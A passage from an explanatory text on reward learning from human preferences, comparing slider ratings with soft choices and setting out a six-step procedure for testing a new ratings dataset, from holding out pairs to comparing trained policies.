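A trained model can score below a guess because it concentrates its predictions. For example, at σ = 0.35, a model that always predicted the middle of the slider would score about -36 on marks spread evenly across the slider.

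The comparison assumes natural logarithms and probabilities of recorded positions, neither of which the paper states. With logarithms to base 2, guessing would score -43.9, and all three slider conditions would score well above that. But base 2 is hard to reconcile with the noise scale. At σ = 0.35, no position between the ends can have a probability above 11.4 per cent, so ten perfectly predicted marks there would score no higher than -31.4 in base 2. Averages of -29.7 and -28.8 would be possible only if people often marked the ends and the robot predicted this well. The researchers' published code should show whether both assumptions hold, and is worth checking before relying on these scores.

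If the logarithms are natural, the studies still show that the slider predicted slider marks better than soft choice did, but not that ten answers were enough to predict an individual's marks well.

Later evidence from language models is also modest, since the small gain that Kaufmann and colleagues found from stated strength could easily be chance.

### A procedure for testing a new dataset

An analyst with a new set of ratings can avoid most of these problems by planning the test before fitting anything.

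1. **Hold out whole pairs.** If several people rated the same pair, or one person rated it twice, all those ratings should go into the same part of the data. For language models, it is safer to hold out whole prompts. The held-out pairs should also be varied. Bıyık found that randomly generated trajectories are mostly uninteresting, such as a car that barely moves, and that a test set full of them can make random queries look as good as carefully chosen ones. He therefore picked test trajectories that differed from each other by a minimum distance. Some of the test questions should be plain choices.

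2. **Fit a model to the same answers without their strength.** The analyst reduces each rating to "first", "second" or "about equal" and fits a choice model. Since the people and pairs are the same, any difference must come from the strength information or the way the model uses it. This does not replace a test with real choices, because people may answer differently when they have no slider.

3. **Compare curves and noise models on the held-out ratings.** Every model should give probabilities for the same recorded positions. A continuous density has to be converted first, which for steps of 0.1 means integrating it over an interval 0.1 wide. The baselines should include guessing evenly and guessing each position as often as it occurs in the training data. The second is harder to beat if people often mark 0 or the ends.

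4. **Inspect the residuals.** The analyst subtracts the average mark that the model predicts from each recorded mark, and plots the result against the prediction. If the residuals average zero in the middle but drift away towards the ends, the response curve is probably wrong, and the additivity test can confirm it. A few very large residuals suggest slips. Residuals that differ by annotator suggest personal scales, and residuals that differ by drink or route suggest that the reward lacks a feature.

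5. **Compare per minute as well as per query.** Wilde and colleagues asked how easy the questions were but do not report how long people took. Suppose that a choice takes 3 seconds and a slider mark takes 8, once the annotator has seen the options. If watching two videos takes 30 seconds, the gains of 0.20 and 0.14 bits in the earlier example amount to 0.32 bits per minute for the slider and 0.25 for soft choice. If the options are short texts that take 5 seconds to read, soft choice is ahead, at 1.05 bits per minute against 0.92.

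6. **Test the optimised behaviour.** The analyst trains one policy on the reward from ratings and another on the reward from choices, using the same amount of annotator time. People then compare the results without knowing which is which. If they truly prefer the first policy 60 per cent of the time, the test needs about 200 independent comparisons for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

Measuring a reward model's accuracy cannot replace training policies with it and measuring their returns. In the Walker2d task of Kaufmann and colleagues, the ResponseRank reward model picked the better clip 100.0 per cent of the time and the Bradley-Terry model 99.6 per cent, but the policies trained with ResponseRank had slightly lower returns on average. In highway merging, ResponseRank was slightly less accurate, at 84.3 against 84.5 per cent, but its policies had slightly higher returns. Both differences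 in returns are within the margin of error.
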